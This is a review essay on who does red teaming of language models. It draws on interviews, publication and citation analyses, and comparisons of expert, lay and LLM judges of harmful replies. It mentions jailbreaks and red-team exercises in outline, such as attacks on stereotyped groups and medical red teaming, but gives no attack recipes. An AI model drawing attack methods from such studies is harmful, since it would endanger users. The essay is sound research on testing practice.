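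Researchers who depend on a company's models can also lose access to them. One participant's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside programs use its models, after OpenAI flagged the laboratory for violating its terms of use. The laboratory's study required generating and evaluating harmful content, which is hard to avoid in red teaming.

### Where their own knowledge ran out

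Participants often found it difficult to say whether an attack had succeeded. Two of them were unsure whether it would be a copyright violation, and therefore a success for the red team, if a model supplied the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song on request. One of the two had also removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because their labels did not match his understanding of a violation. He may well have been right, but he was deciding a legal question on his own authority, and the change could alter a model's measured success rate without making the model any safer.

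A participant working abroad struggled with prompts about smoking cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he did his research. This is a less convincing case for bringing in a lawyer, since he could have looked up both laws in a few minutes. But he could not have looked up which country's law a chatbot with users in both countries should follow, or whether it should refuse to discuss a legal drug with anyone.

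In the third case, a participant in South Korea pointed out that "that's a good question", a common way to begin an answer in English, sounds strange in Korean. A native speaker can catch this problem without further expertise, but a team that translated English test prompts and checked the replies for accuracy would probably miss it. An awkward phrase does little harm in itself. If the team wanted to know when an odd tone becomes insulting, and to whom, a sociolinguist would be more useful than a native speaker.

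Another participant's comparison between English and Chinese had higher stakes. The participant asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect eyesight. The English answer sarcastically warned that it would inevitably ruin the user's vision, while the Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A bilingual computer scientist can see that the answers conflict, but would need someone who knows about eyes to judge how wrong each one is.

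One participant observed that jailbreaks are not always as harmful as they look, because a model asked how to build a bomb may reply with inaccurate or fictional steps. A team has to decide whether such a reply counts as a failure of the model's safety training or only as a factual error.

### What they said about collaboration

None of the 22 participants reported collaborating with experts from outside computer science on red teaming language models, though some had other experience with interdisciplinary work. One had worked with biologists on drug discovery, another had worked with cognitive scientists on AI agents, and a third had an adviser with a background in social science.

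Some participants thought such experts would help. One considered humanities and social science scholars more sensitive to certain ideas, and also wanted professionals to check answers about poison gas. Another said good definitions of new kinds of harm could guide the search for attacks. This would be a modest form of cooperation, since the outside experts would supply the categories and the search would continue as before.

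People from outside computer science may still have contributed to these datasets. People outside the research teams answered questions about stigma, entered jailbreaking competitions, talked to models in Spanish and Basque, and labelled replies for pay. Some of them may have been nurses or linguists. If so, nobody recruited them for that knowledge, and they had no evident say over what the test was for, so they had at most a service role.

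The evidence also depends on what participants chose to mention. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues coded the interviews for collaborations and expert evaluation, but they adapted the questions to each participant and skipped some. A participant might have consulted a lawyer friend for an afternoon and not thought it worth reporting, but is less likely to have forgotten a sociologist who helped design the dataset.

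### What the sample leaves out

The recruitment method made the researchers likely to meet computer scientists. Machine-learning researchers share their work on Hugging Face and Papers with Code. A psychiatrist who tests chatbots and publishes the results in a medical journal has little reason to upload the prompts there under the heading "red teaming". Because the researchers then ranked people by downloads, stars and citations, they favoured work that other computer scientists already used.

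Company teams are nearly absent from the interviews. Much of their red teaming is confidential, so researchers are less likely to find them through a public dataset. The industry practitioners they did invite were also less likely to accept (3 of 16, or 19 per cent) than the others (19 of 60, or 32 per cent). *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes industry red teaming as increasingly spread across teams that include policy analysts, domain experts and product managers. If that is correct, the interviews largely missed the workplaces where a computer scientist is most likely to have colleagues from other fields.

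There are also published exceptions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists nine manual red-teaming works in which domain experts took part. Even a random sample of 22 practitioners could have missed people like these. If 13 per cent had worked with outside experts, such a sample would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.87²² ≈ 0.05). The actual sample was not random, so the uncertainty is greater.

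For these reasons, the interviews are good evidence about people who produce popular public datasets and attack methods, most of them in universities. They are too narrow to show that red teamers in general do not work with other disciplines. The people they cover are still an important group, because many other teams build on their datasets.

### Interviews that reached other people

Three other interview studies recruited differently and included a wider range of people. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) covers people who began attacking chatbots on their own initiative in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) combines interviews with visits to three public testing events. *Organization Matters* is about red teamers in China.

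| Study | Interviews | Where the researchers looked | Whom they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | 28, in December 2022 and January 2023 | Online discussions of jailbreaking, then participants' suggestions | Mostly technical and research jobs, but also an artist, a game designer and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm |
| Singh and colleagues | 26, nearly all between August and December 2023 | Their own professional networks and public events, then participants' suggestions | Company staff, academics, auditors, officials, contracted red teamers and students |
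| *Organization Matters* | 17 | Professional and social networking sites, then participants' suggestions | Company and university red teamers, engineers, a product manager and an outside expert in risk management |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 | Public datasets and papers | Computer scientists, mostly PhD students |

Formal red teams for language models barely existed when Inie and colleagues began their study, so the researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing an existing one. They started analysing after the first interview and used what they learned to shape the later ones, for example by asking people to attack a model live on a shared screen. They described red teaming as a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits, which people pursued largely out of curiosity and for fun.

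Eight of the participants in Inie and colleagues' study had doctorates, two had finished their education at high school and one had dropped out of community college. Attacking a chatbot required only ordinary language, so people with little technical training could join in. The participants varied in occupation and schooling, but not necessarily in discipline. The study did not list their fields, and an artist who jailbreaks a chatbot for amusement may draw on no more scholarship than an engineer does.

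This study and the CHI interviews recruited participants from different places, one from online forums and the other from collections of datasets. That difference could produce the contrast between a mixed crowd of amateurs and computer scientists even if the people doing red teaming had not changed. The evidence therefore does not support a story of decline in which computer scientists replaced the amateurs within about two years.

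Singh and colleagues give the clearest evidence that outsiders were already taking part in red teaming in 2023. One of their interviewees, a specialist in human rights impact assessment, had contracted for many technology companies and used red teaming to gather evidence that a system might affect freedom of expression or fair working conditions. An academic whom several companies had hired to test their models said that each model taught her to go deeper with the next. An expert on auditing algorithms talked at length about working with psychologists on how their disciplines understand harm differently.

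Roxana Daneshjou, a physician and machine-learning researcher, described what goes wrong when studies lack domain experts. Many papers report how well models answer questions from the United States medical licensing exam, but in her view those questions do not really reflect the practice of medicine. She had also read computer-vision papers in which the task setup showed that no domain expert had been involved. Correcting the labels afterward would not fix such a study, because the task would still not match a problem that doctors face.

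The people Singh and colleagues interviewed hoped to combine knowledge of AI, knowledge of a professional field, and cultural expertise, the researchers' term for a sense, gained by living among particular groups, of what they find harmful. A community college student at the DEF CON event tested a model by asking about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. A security practitioner admitted that he was hard to offend and did not know how to set limits that would suit people unlike him.

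One consultant on AI governance complained about a "lack of respect for expertise in testing". The consultant said that companies and their contractors were recruiting people with no knowledge of AI and no training in how to run a test, and asked why anyone should trust their results. This worry is reasonable when a company gives a doctor an hour to break a chatbot, but weaker when the doctor is part of a team, deciding what counts as a dangerous answer while an experienced tester works out how to provoke one.

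Singh and colleagues sought a range of opinions rather than a representative sample. They started recruiting with their own contacts at organisations concerned with AI's effects on society, and several participants came through the DEF CON event. The interviews show that physicians, human rights specialists and artists have tested models, but not how often teams include them.

*AURA* (2024) also interviewed red teamers, but it is mainly about the well-being of people who handle harmful content. Some of its red teamers worked from prepared lists of prompts, and one divided the work according to the team's strengths. A specialist who joins only to run a prepared list cannot influence what it tests. Ji and Shea-Blymyer of CSET interviewed 17 practitioners about testing and reporting, and presented the work at DEF CON. According to a summary published by AI Village, a group that organises AI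 events there, participants agreed that a report should describe the threat model (who might cause the harm, and how), the methods, the harms found and what developers need to know to fix them.

The interviews in *Organization Matters* come closest to a direct counterexample to the CHI finding, but they also show that an outsider's presence may change little. The expert in risk and crisis management had joined a project to test a government chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Someone who studies crises could presumably have suggested other ways for a government chatbot to do damage, such as giving confusing advice during a flood, but the list left him little room to do so.

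Another participant, an engineer, was helping to build and test a therapy chatbot, and psychologists had more influence on that project. They advised the team during early mock-ups and testing, and counsellors from partner institutions met test users who showed signs of distress. Yet the engineer found that the psychologists did not understand how generative AI worked. Questionnaires that caused no trouble in a clinic confused users or made them impatient in a chatbot, so the team shortened the questionnaires.

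The engineers had found that the chatbot's users were giving up on the long questionnaire, which the psychologists' clinical experience had not led them to predict. But shortening a psychological questionnaire can change what it measures, and psychologists are routinely trained to check for this. The engineers still needed a psychologist to tell them whether the short version could identify a person in danger.

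## What publications show about who works with whom

Publication records cover tens of thousands of people, compared with a few dozen for interviews. But author lists often leave out people who gave advice, wrote prompts for pay or graded replies. For example, a count of authors would miss all the eating-disorder specialists who contributed to Winecoff and Klyman's harm categories. And a linguist who is listed as an author may only have labeled data.

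### What red-teaming papers record

While looking for people to interview, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recorded who had produced the 107 datasets and code repositories they found. Academics had produced 39, academics and companies together 34, companies alone 19 and open-source communities 15. Universities therefore had a part in about two thirds of the projects and companies in about half. These figures show that people who make red-teaming datasets often work with other organisations, but not whether they work across disciplines, since a psychology department and a computer science department would both count as academic.

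*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six early exercises that companies or event organisers had described publicly, including the tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the DEF CON event. It identifies three types of team: handpicked specialists in subjects such as healthcare, law and national security; crowds made up of crowdworkers or people attending a public event; and language models that did the attacking. Crowd members typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task and concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, whereas specialists had fewer limits on their time. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months.

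Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaking. The papers focused mainly on the type of risk and the method of attack, and less on who was on the team. Only 20 relied entirely on people writing and checking prompts by hand. These people were typically the researchers, a technology company's internal auditors or outside contractors such as crowdworkers. Another 42 combined manual work with AI, and the remaining 42 used automatic searches or attacks on particular parts of a system.

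Most of the papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed tested for harms that people define differently. Of these, 69 dealt only with such harms, for which hate speech is the standard example, and 14 also dealt with harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as leaking private data. The first category of harms is very broad and even includes instructions for building a bomb, which some people find acceptable in some contexts. Still, it matters most in these papers who decided what counted as harmful. The survey suggests that researchers saw little need to report whether other disciplines took part. It cannot show that none did, because a team that a paper doesn't describe may have included a sociologist.

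### Who writes about AI and society

The most direct evidence on authors' disciplines covers AI research as a whole. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) analysed 101,919 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2014 and 2024. They classified each author by earlier publications. Authors with at least 90 per cent of their earlier work in one broad area (computing and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, or social sciences and humanities) were labelled with that area, and everyone else got two labels. The researchers then trained a program to identify sentences about ethical values or social problems, including safety, fairness, misinformation and health.

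Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists or medical researchers, wrote about these subjects most. On average, they discussed them in 20.9 per cent of the sentences in their abstracts, introductions and conclusions, compared with 7.8 per cent for teams made up only of computer scientists. A social problem was the main question in 35 per cent of the social-science teams' papers and 8 per cent of the computer-science teams' papers. Yet the social-science teams' share of all sentences on these subjects fell from 25.7 per cent in 2014 to 3.8 per cent in 2024, while the computer-science teams' share rose from 49.0 to 71.2 per cent.

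Teams with natural scientists or medical researchers made up the remaining quarter, and their share hardly changed (25.3 per cent in 2014, 25.0 per cent in 2024). Computer scientists working without other disciplines therefore gained almost exactly the share that the social-science teams lost. Teams with members from all three areas are counted in the remaining quarter, so the share of teams with social scientists is somewhat higher than 3.8 per cent.

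If the total number of such sentences grew about sevenfold over the decade, the social-science teams wrote roughly as many in 2024 as in 2014, despite their smaller share. In that case, social scientists kept working on the subject, but computer scientists took it up much faster than others did.

The labels also have faults. A computer scientist with a fifth of their papers in social science gets both labels, and can apparently make a team interdisciplinary on their own. On the other hand, Markus and colleagues acknowledge that people who apply computing to social science may count as computer scientists because of their training or careers. As that field grows, some of the apparent decline could come from social scientists who publish mostly in computing. The paper also gives the share of interdisciplinary teams as about 75 per cent, but its chart shows computer-science-only teams in the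 majority every year, so the figure probably refers to them.

The study makes it less likely that the pattern in the CHI interviews was an accident of recruitment. Computer scientists working without collaborators from other fields now write most of the technical literature on AI's social effects, and it would be surprising if red teaming were very different. But the study doesn't separate red teaming from other topics. It also counts sentences without judging their quality, so a team that writes a lot about hate speech but defines it badly would still get a high count.

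### Language model papers in other fields

Collaboration looks healthier in a count that takes in medicine, business and the other fields where people use language models. Li, Dinh and colleagues (2024), in *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall*, collected 59,293 papers about these models from October 2018 to September 2024. They measured the variety of departments on each paper with Shannon entropy:

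H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here p₁ is the share of authors from the first department, p₂ the share from the second, and so on. H is 0 if all the authors come from one department and 1 if they are split evenly between two. A paper with two authors from one department, two from another and one from a third scores about 1.52. Li and colleagues calculated the same measure for authors' institutions.

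After ChatGPT's release, both measures rose faster in computer science and in social science than in two comparison groups, one of machine-learning papers and one of papers on neither subject. But both started low. Computer science papers on language models had significantly less varied teams than those in medicine and several other health-related fields, although Li and colleagues suggest that longer author lists in health research may be part of the reason. In most fields the typical paper still scored zero, meaning its authors all came from one place.

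Entropy also doesn't measure how different two departments are. Li and colleagues deliberately kept closely related departments separate, so a paper by a computer scientist and a computer engineer scores 1, the same as a paper by a computer scientist and a sociologist. The rise could therefore come largely from cooperation between closely related technical departments. Only 22,453 of the papers (38 per cent) had complete department information. Many of the papers are also about using language models, for instance to process health records, which gives a doctor an obvious reason to work with a programmer. Testing a chatbot for hate speech may not give a sociologist and a programmer as obvious a reason to work together.

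*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), a study of scientists in general, found that those who rely heavily on AI for writing have collaborators from more fields than other scientists do, and already did before 2023. But for these heavy users, having such collaborators is less closely associated with interdisciplinary work than it is for others, and the association weakened further after 2022. The study suggests that heavy users can increasingly combine knowledge from different fields with less help from colleagues in those fields. If so, a red-teaming paper that draws heavily on sociology is weaker evidence than it used to be that a sociologist worked on it.

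### The split between safety and ethics

Even within computing, people who study the harms of AI do not always work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined safety researchers and ethics researchers. They use "safety" for technical work on keeping AI systems reliable and under control, and "ethics" for work on matters such as fairness, accountability and discrimination. Red teaming spans both areas. The study's search terms for safety include "red teaming" and "jailbreaking", and its terms for ethics include "hate speech", "stereotyping" and "content moderation".

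Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for safety and ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classed papers that matched only safety terms as safety, papers that matched only ethics terms as ethics, and the rest as mixed. They sorted authors the same way, using all of each author's papers. Their main network includes the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection and links any two who wrote a paper together.

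They then measured homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same camp. Suppose A, B and C work on safety, and D, E and F on ethics. A, B and C have all written papers with one another. D has written with E, E with F, and C with D. Five of these six links stay within a camp, so homophily is 5/6, or 83 per cent. If the links stayed the same and the six labels were shuffled at random among the authors, homophily would average 40 per cent, because six of the 15 possible pairs of authors share a label.

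The real network happens to have almost the same homophily as this small one. The table compares the real network's homophily and the study's other main results with the values expected if the labels were random.

| Measure | Observed | With random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links within one camp | 83.1% | About 51% (calculated from the sizes of the camps) | 32 points |
| Shortest paths between camps that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 5.1 points |
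| Shortest paths between camps that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 1.7 points |
| Cross-camp pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% | −4.6 points |

Homophily is far above chance, but the 83.1 per cent figure appears to leave out the 2,328 of 4,564 authors who had matched both safety and ethics terms. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. If every link joins two authors who each belong to only one camp, those percentages imply 277 safety links and 214 ethics links for every 100 that cross between camps. Links within a camp would then make up 491 of every 591, which matches the reported 83.1 per cent. So people who stick to one subject seldom write with people who stick to the other. Just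 over half the authors in the network do some work on both, though it may be very little, because the safety terms include words as ordinary as "testing" and "validation".

The results on shortest paths are much less striking. In the small example, every route between the camps runs through C and D. In the real network, the 1 per cent of authors with the most co-authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between camps, compared with 52.9 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random. Most of this concentration exists because a few people write with many others, whatever the subject. Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the camps fragile because the top 1 per cent's share fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but the same happened in the networks with shuffled labels.

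About a fifth fewer cross-camp pairs were within five steps of each other than chance would predict. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, compared with 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. The share of cross-camp pairs within seven steps was one percentage point below the average for pairs within a camp, a difference that was not statistically significant.

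The study is only indirect evidence of whether computer scientists work with other disciplines. Two computer scientists, one who studies jailbreaks and one who studies biased hiring software, would count as a link between camps, while a philosopher and a programmer who write about fairness together would count as staying inside one. Sociologists who publish only in sociology journals do not appear, because all twelve conferences are in computing. The study does show that specialists in attacking models and specialists in discrimination seldom write papers together, even when they attend the same kind of conference. A red team drawn from one camp could lack knowledge that exists elsewhere in computer science, and it could fill that gap without leaving the discipline.

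### What AI researchers read

Wallach and colleagues concede that computer scientists could also learn from other fields by reading. Citations are a rough measure of how much they do. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced about 3.1 million citations from some 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the branch of computing that produced today's chatbots. Of these, 81.8 per cent went to computer science, 7.6 per cent to linguistics, 2.6 per cent to psychology and 1.0 per cent to sociology.

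The field used to look further afield. About 54 per cent of its citations went to computer science in 1990, and 83 per cent did in 2020. Wahle and colleagues summarise the change with an index that can be read as the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields:

CFDI = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Each p is one field's share of the citations. A literature that divided its citations equally between computer science and linguistics would score 0.5, and one that divided them nine to one would score 0.18. The score for natural language processing fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, its lowest value. Among citations to fields outside computer science, the share going to linguistics fell the most, from 60.3 per cent in 2000 to 26.9 per cent in 2020, while the shares going to mathematics and psychology rose.

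Percentages like these can fall even if researchers read as much linguistics as ever, because there is much more computer science to cite. The data end in 2022, before most red teaming of chatbots began. They reflect the habits of the field that many red teamers came from, including most of those in the CHI interviews.

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced citations from the 1950s onward and found a similar narrowing in AI as a whole. Early AI researchers drew strongly on philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science.

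Social scientists also neglect AI research. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank and colleagues found that social scientists' citations of AI research had not kept pace with its growth. They thought that AI researchers' preference for specialised conferences over journals made their work harder for outsiders to follow. Social scientists were also less likely to cite AI research from companies. If that is still true, it matters for red teaming, because companies were involved in about half of the datasets that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found. Sociologists who follow only academic work on AI could easily miss the tests that most need their criticism.

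## What controlled comparisons show about who attacks and who judges

Author lists can show that a team contained only computer scientists, but not whether other people would have got different results. To find that out, researchers have to change the people and keep the rest of the test the same. They have done this several times with judges but rarely with attackers. Apparently, no published experiment compares mixed teams with purely technical ones.

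### Matching people to the group under attack

The fullest comparison is *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google study in which 313 people in the United States tested one of the company's models in English. Of these, 225 attacked the model, producing 8,360 dialogues, and 286 judged the results, so most did both.

A program generated the instructions for each attack by filling in a template with random values. The instructions specified which rule of a content policy the attacker should make the model break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate, such as someone looking up facts. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target by race, gender or both. The attacker chose the topic. The conversations averaged about 16 turns.

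Half the attacks on a group came from members of that group and half from outsiders. The judges normally belonged to the group, but the researchers also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison. Two judges rated each dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If the two ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the dialogue and both explanations before giving another rating.

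In the table, "matched" people belonged to the group under attack. The judges' figures are the share of dialogues they rated as definitely or probably breaking the rule, and the attackers' figures are the share of attacks that succeeded. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if matching had no effect.

| | Matched | Unmatched | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
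| Judges, stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Judges, both rules combined | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Attackers, the rule they were told to break | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attackers, any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The combined figure for unmatched judges is unreliable. The paper gives it as 30 per cent in the text, 39 in the table in the main part and 38 in a table in the appendix. None of these fits the separate results. Unmatched judges flagged about 41 per cent of dialogues under each rule, and the combined rate should lie between those two figures. The separate figures are more consistent across the paper. For hate speech, the appendix gives 40 per cent instead of 41.

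Going by the hate speech figures, a company could lower its reported attack success rate from 50 to 41 per cent by changing only the judges. But only 17 per cent of the dialogues had judges of both kinds, so some of the gap could come from differences between the dialogues. The study also can't show which figure is right, because there was no independent standard to check either group against. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of a group are better placed to say what is hateful towards it and that their view should take priority, which is partly a claim about who ought to decide.

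The judges' explanations suggest that matched and unmatched judges differed in what they objected to, not only in how strict they were. Matched judges objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, a category that includes calling disabled people "inspirational". Unmatched judges seemed more likely to fault the model for not challenging a user's prejudiced remark, but also more willing to excuse a reply because it contained a disclaimer.

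Among attackers, neither difference was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that background makes no difference. For breaking any rule, the rounded figures are compatible with matched attackers doing anywhere from about 1 percentage point worse to about 13 points better. The instructions may also have hidden a difference, because they specified which rule to break and whom to target. The researchers acknowledge that such constraints may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise. They had also hoped that matched attackers would write more realistic attacks, but a success rate does not measure realism.

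In one study, which tested one model in English, background mattered more for judging than for attacking. The study provides little evidence about academic disciplines, because only medical professionals judged the dialogues about medicine and only professional fact-checkers judged those about public affairs, so their ratings can't be compared with other people's.

The researchers also did not test whether the third judge made the results more accurate. The third judges typically weighed both explanations instead of picking a side, for example on whether a fictional story containing stereotypes promotes them. Agreement between judges was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement arose because judges interpreted the instructions differently, which clearer instructions might have reduced.

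### Judges from different professions

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) came closer to comparing disciplines in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*. They asked health equity experts, who deal with unfair differences in health between groups, and physicians to rate answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. Both used the same form, which listed six kinds of bias, such as stereotypical language or a failure to challenge a prejudiced question.

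On 240 questions, 100 of them adversarial, physicians reported bias in 7.8 per cent of ratings and equity experts in 22.0 per cent. But on a larger set of only adversarial questions, the rates were 14.1 per cent for physicians and 12.6 per cent for equity experts, a difference too small to show which group reports more bias. A team that ran only one of these tests could conclude that using equity experts instead of physicians nearly triples the measured rate of bias, or that it makes no difference, depending on the test.

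Physicians and equity experts also differed when they compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to ordinary health questions with its predecessor's. Physicians saw a difference in bias in 4.0 per cent of cases and equity experts in 21.3 per cent, usually in favour of the newer model. A company that relied on physicians alone would have had much less evidence that its new model was less biased.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared experts, lay people and an LLM as judges of model answers. They wrote 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health, and had two OpenAI models answer each. Ten dietitians then chose the better answers to the diet questions, and ten clinical psychologists did so for the mental health questions. GPT-4 and ten lay people per subject made the same comparisons.

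GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64 per cent of the time and with the psychologists 60 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Experts agreed with each other more often (75 and 72 per cent). GPT-4 agreed with lay people 80 per cent of the time. With 25 questions per subject, the gap between 64 and 80 per cent is about four questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four points, or about one question.

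The explanations are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it guessed at a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat longer answers as clearer, whereas the experts worried that too much detail could overwhelm a client. The study compared answers on overall quality rather than danger, and its models are now old. Even so, it suggests that lay raters alone are not enough to validate an LLM judge, because both may miss the same problems.

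Lay raters can be inconsistent as well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings for prompts with the same meaning could differ by 100 points depending on the wording. It suggests having experts check which content lay raters don't know enough to judge.

### LLM judges against clinicians and lawyers

Newer LLM judges also disagree with professionals, but not always in the same direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four of these judges with human raters on the same 50 medical replies. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 replies that the human raters considered inappropriate and rejected only one that they considered appropriate. Together, the four judges made 54 lenient errors and 11 strict ones.

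In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that deal with patients, the LLM judge scored clinical safety 0.95 points lower than clinicians did, on average. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge. In the most common type of disagreement, which made up about a fifth of the 232 cases, GPT-4o rated a conversation as having high potential for harm and a clinician rated it as best practice.

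A red team that uses an LLM judge therefore has to check the judge's ratings against professionals' ratings on a sample of replies from its own tests, because adding a few points to every success rate won't correct the judge's errors.

The usual way of reporting this check can hide a poor judge. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two mental health experts and a language model decided whether replies from an AI counsellor were harmful. They agreed on 78 to 87 per cent of them, which sounds good. But if nearly all the replies are harmful, two judges will agree most of the time even if they rate at random. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

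κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert and a model each call 90 of 100 replies harmful, and agree on 88 of the 100. They would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. The model labels as harmless only four of the ten replies that the expert considers harmless. *MHSafeEval* reports κ values between 0.33 and 0.39.

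Lawyers have found similar problems. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models sat the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The human examining committee's scores for GPT-4.1 and Bielik, a weak Polish model, differed by 29 points. When GPT-4o marked the papers, it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but its scores for the best and worst papers differed by only five points. It gave high marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, where the committee had found many weaknesses.

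*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), a study of legal answers in Bengali, also found that lawyers distinguished between two models that an LLM judge rated about equally. However, a second statistical test of the lawyers' ratings found no significant difference between the models. The LLM judge did better in *AppellateGen* (2026), where four legal experts reviewed 50 AI-written appeal judgments. Their ratings correlated with the LLM judge's at 0.45 to 0.77, depending on which quality they were rating.

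These legal studies measure the quality of legal work rather than harm, so they are only indirect evidence for red teaming. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested safety judgments directly in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They found that LLM judges were unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance and better on overt harms such as violence. The language and style of the text also affected how consistent the judges were. A team with only a few hours of professional grading should probably use them on professional advice rather than on threats and slurs.

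### When the experts disagree

Replacing an LLM judge with an expert does not guarantee a stable answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated the same 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. They had similar training and used the same scoring guide, which covered eight qualities of a reply.

The researchers measured agreement among the psychiatrists with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the replies rather than from who rated them. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and best on ADHD. On some qualities, two psychiatrists' average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

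In interviews, each psychiatrist gave coherent reasons. One put safety first, another put more weight on keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging their scores produces a compromise that may reflect nobody's clinical judgment. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common each view is, but it shows that a red team's results could depend on which psychiatrist it hired.

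Clinicians agreed more in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), where three of them reviewed 30 conversations between chatbots and simulated teenagers and marked whether each safety criterion applied and whether the chatbot had met it. Their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More specific questions may have helped, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians agreed with each other on safety more than they individually agreed with an LLM judge, but the judge agreed much better with the majority view. An LLM judge could therefore reasonably stand in for a panel's majority and still miss a well-founded minority objection.

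Expert disagreement weakens the case for adding one clinician and treating their ratings as the truth. It is a reason to have several experts, keep each expert's ratings and ask for their reasons, as STAR did. It does not show that computer scientists would judge as well as the psychiatrists, who understood the clinical questions they disagreed about.

### Attackers, translators and mixed teams

Evidence about attackers is much thinner. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from a stereotyped group attacked a model for up to 45 minutes each. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, but found the work mentally demanding and emotionally taxing. The study apparently had no group of outsiders doing the same task, so we can't tell from the 63 per cent success rate whether belonging to the group helped. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) set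 out to compare novices with experts among 92 people writing jailbreaks, but that comparison is about skill rather than discipline.

Studies of language have a similar gap. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), two native speakers translated 363 English attacks by 26 experienced red teamers into Mexican Spanish, and a third checked the results. The translators deliberately did not adapt the prompts to Mexican culture. This was right for comparing how a model behaves in two languages, but it leaves out any attack that only a Mexican author would have thought of. A test of native authorship would have Mexican red teamers write attacks for the same harms in the same number of hours, then compare their prompts with the translations. That may be hard to arrange for languages such as Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, for which *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*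 (2026) describes red teamers as particularly scarce.

Two medical exercises put computer scientists and clinicians on the same teams. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, seated 80 people at tables with at least one expert from each field. The participants wrote 376 prompts, and medically trained reviewers found 20.1 per cent of the 1,504 replies inappropriate. Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, divided 46 people into 12 groups, each with a clinical expert. In about two hours, the groups found 32 prompts that drew potentially harmful replies.

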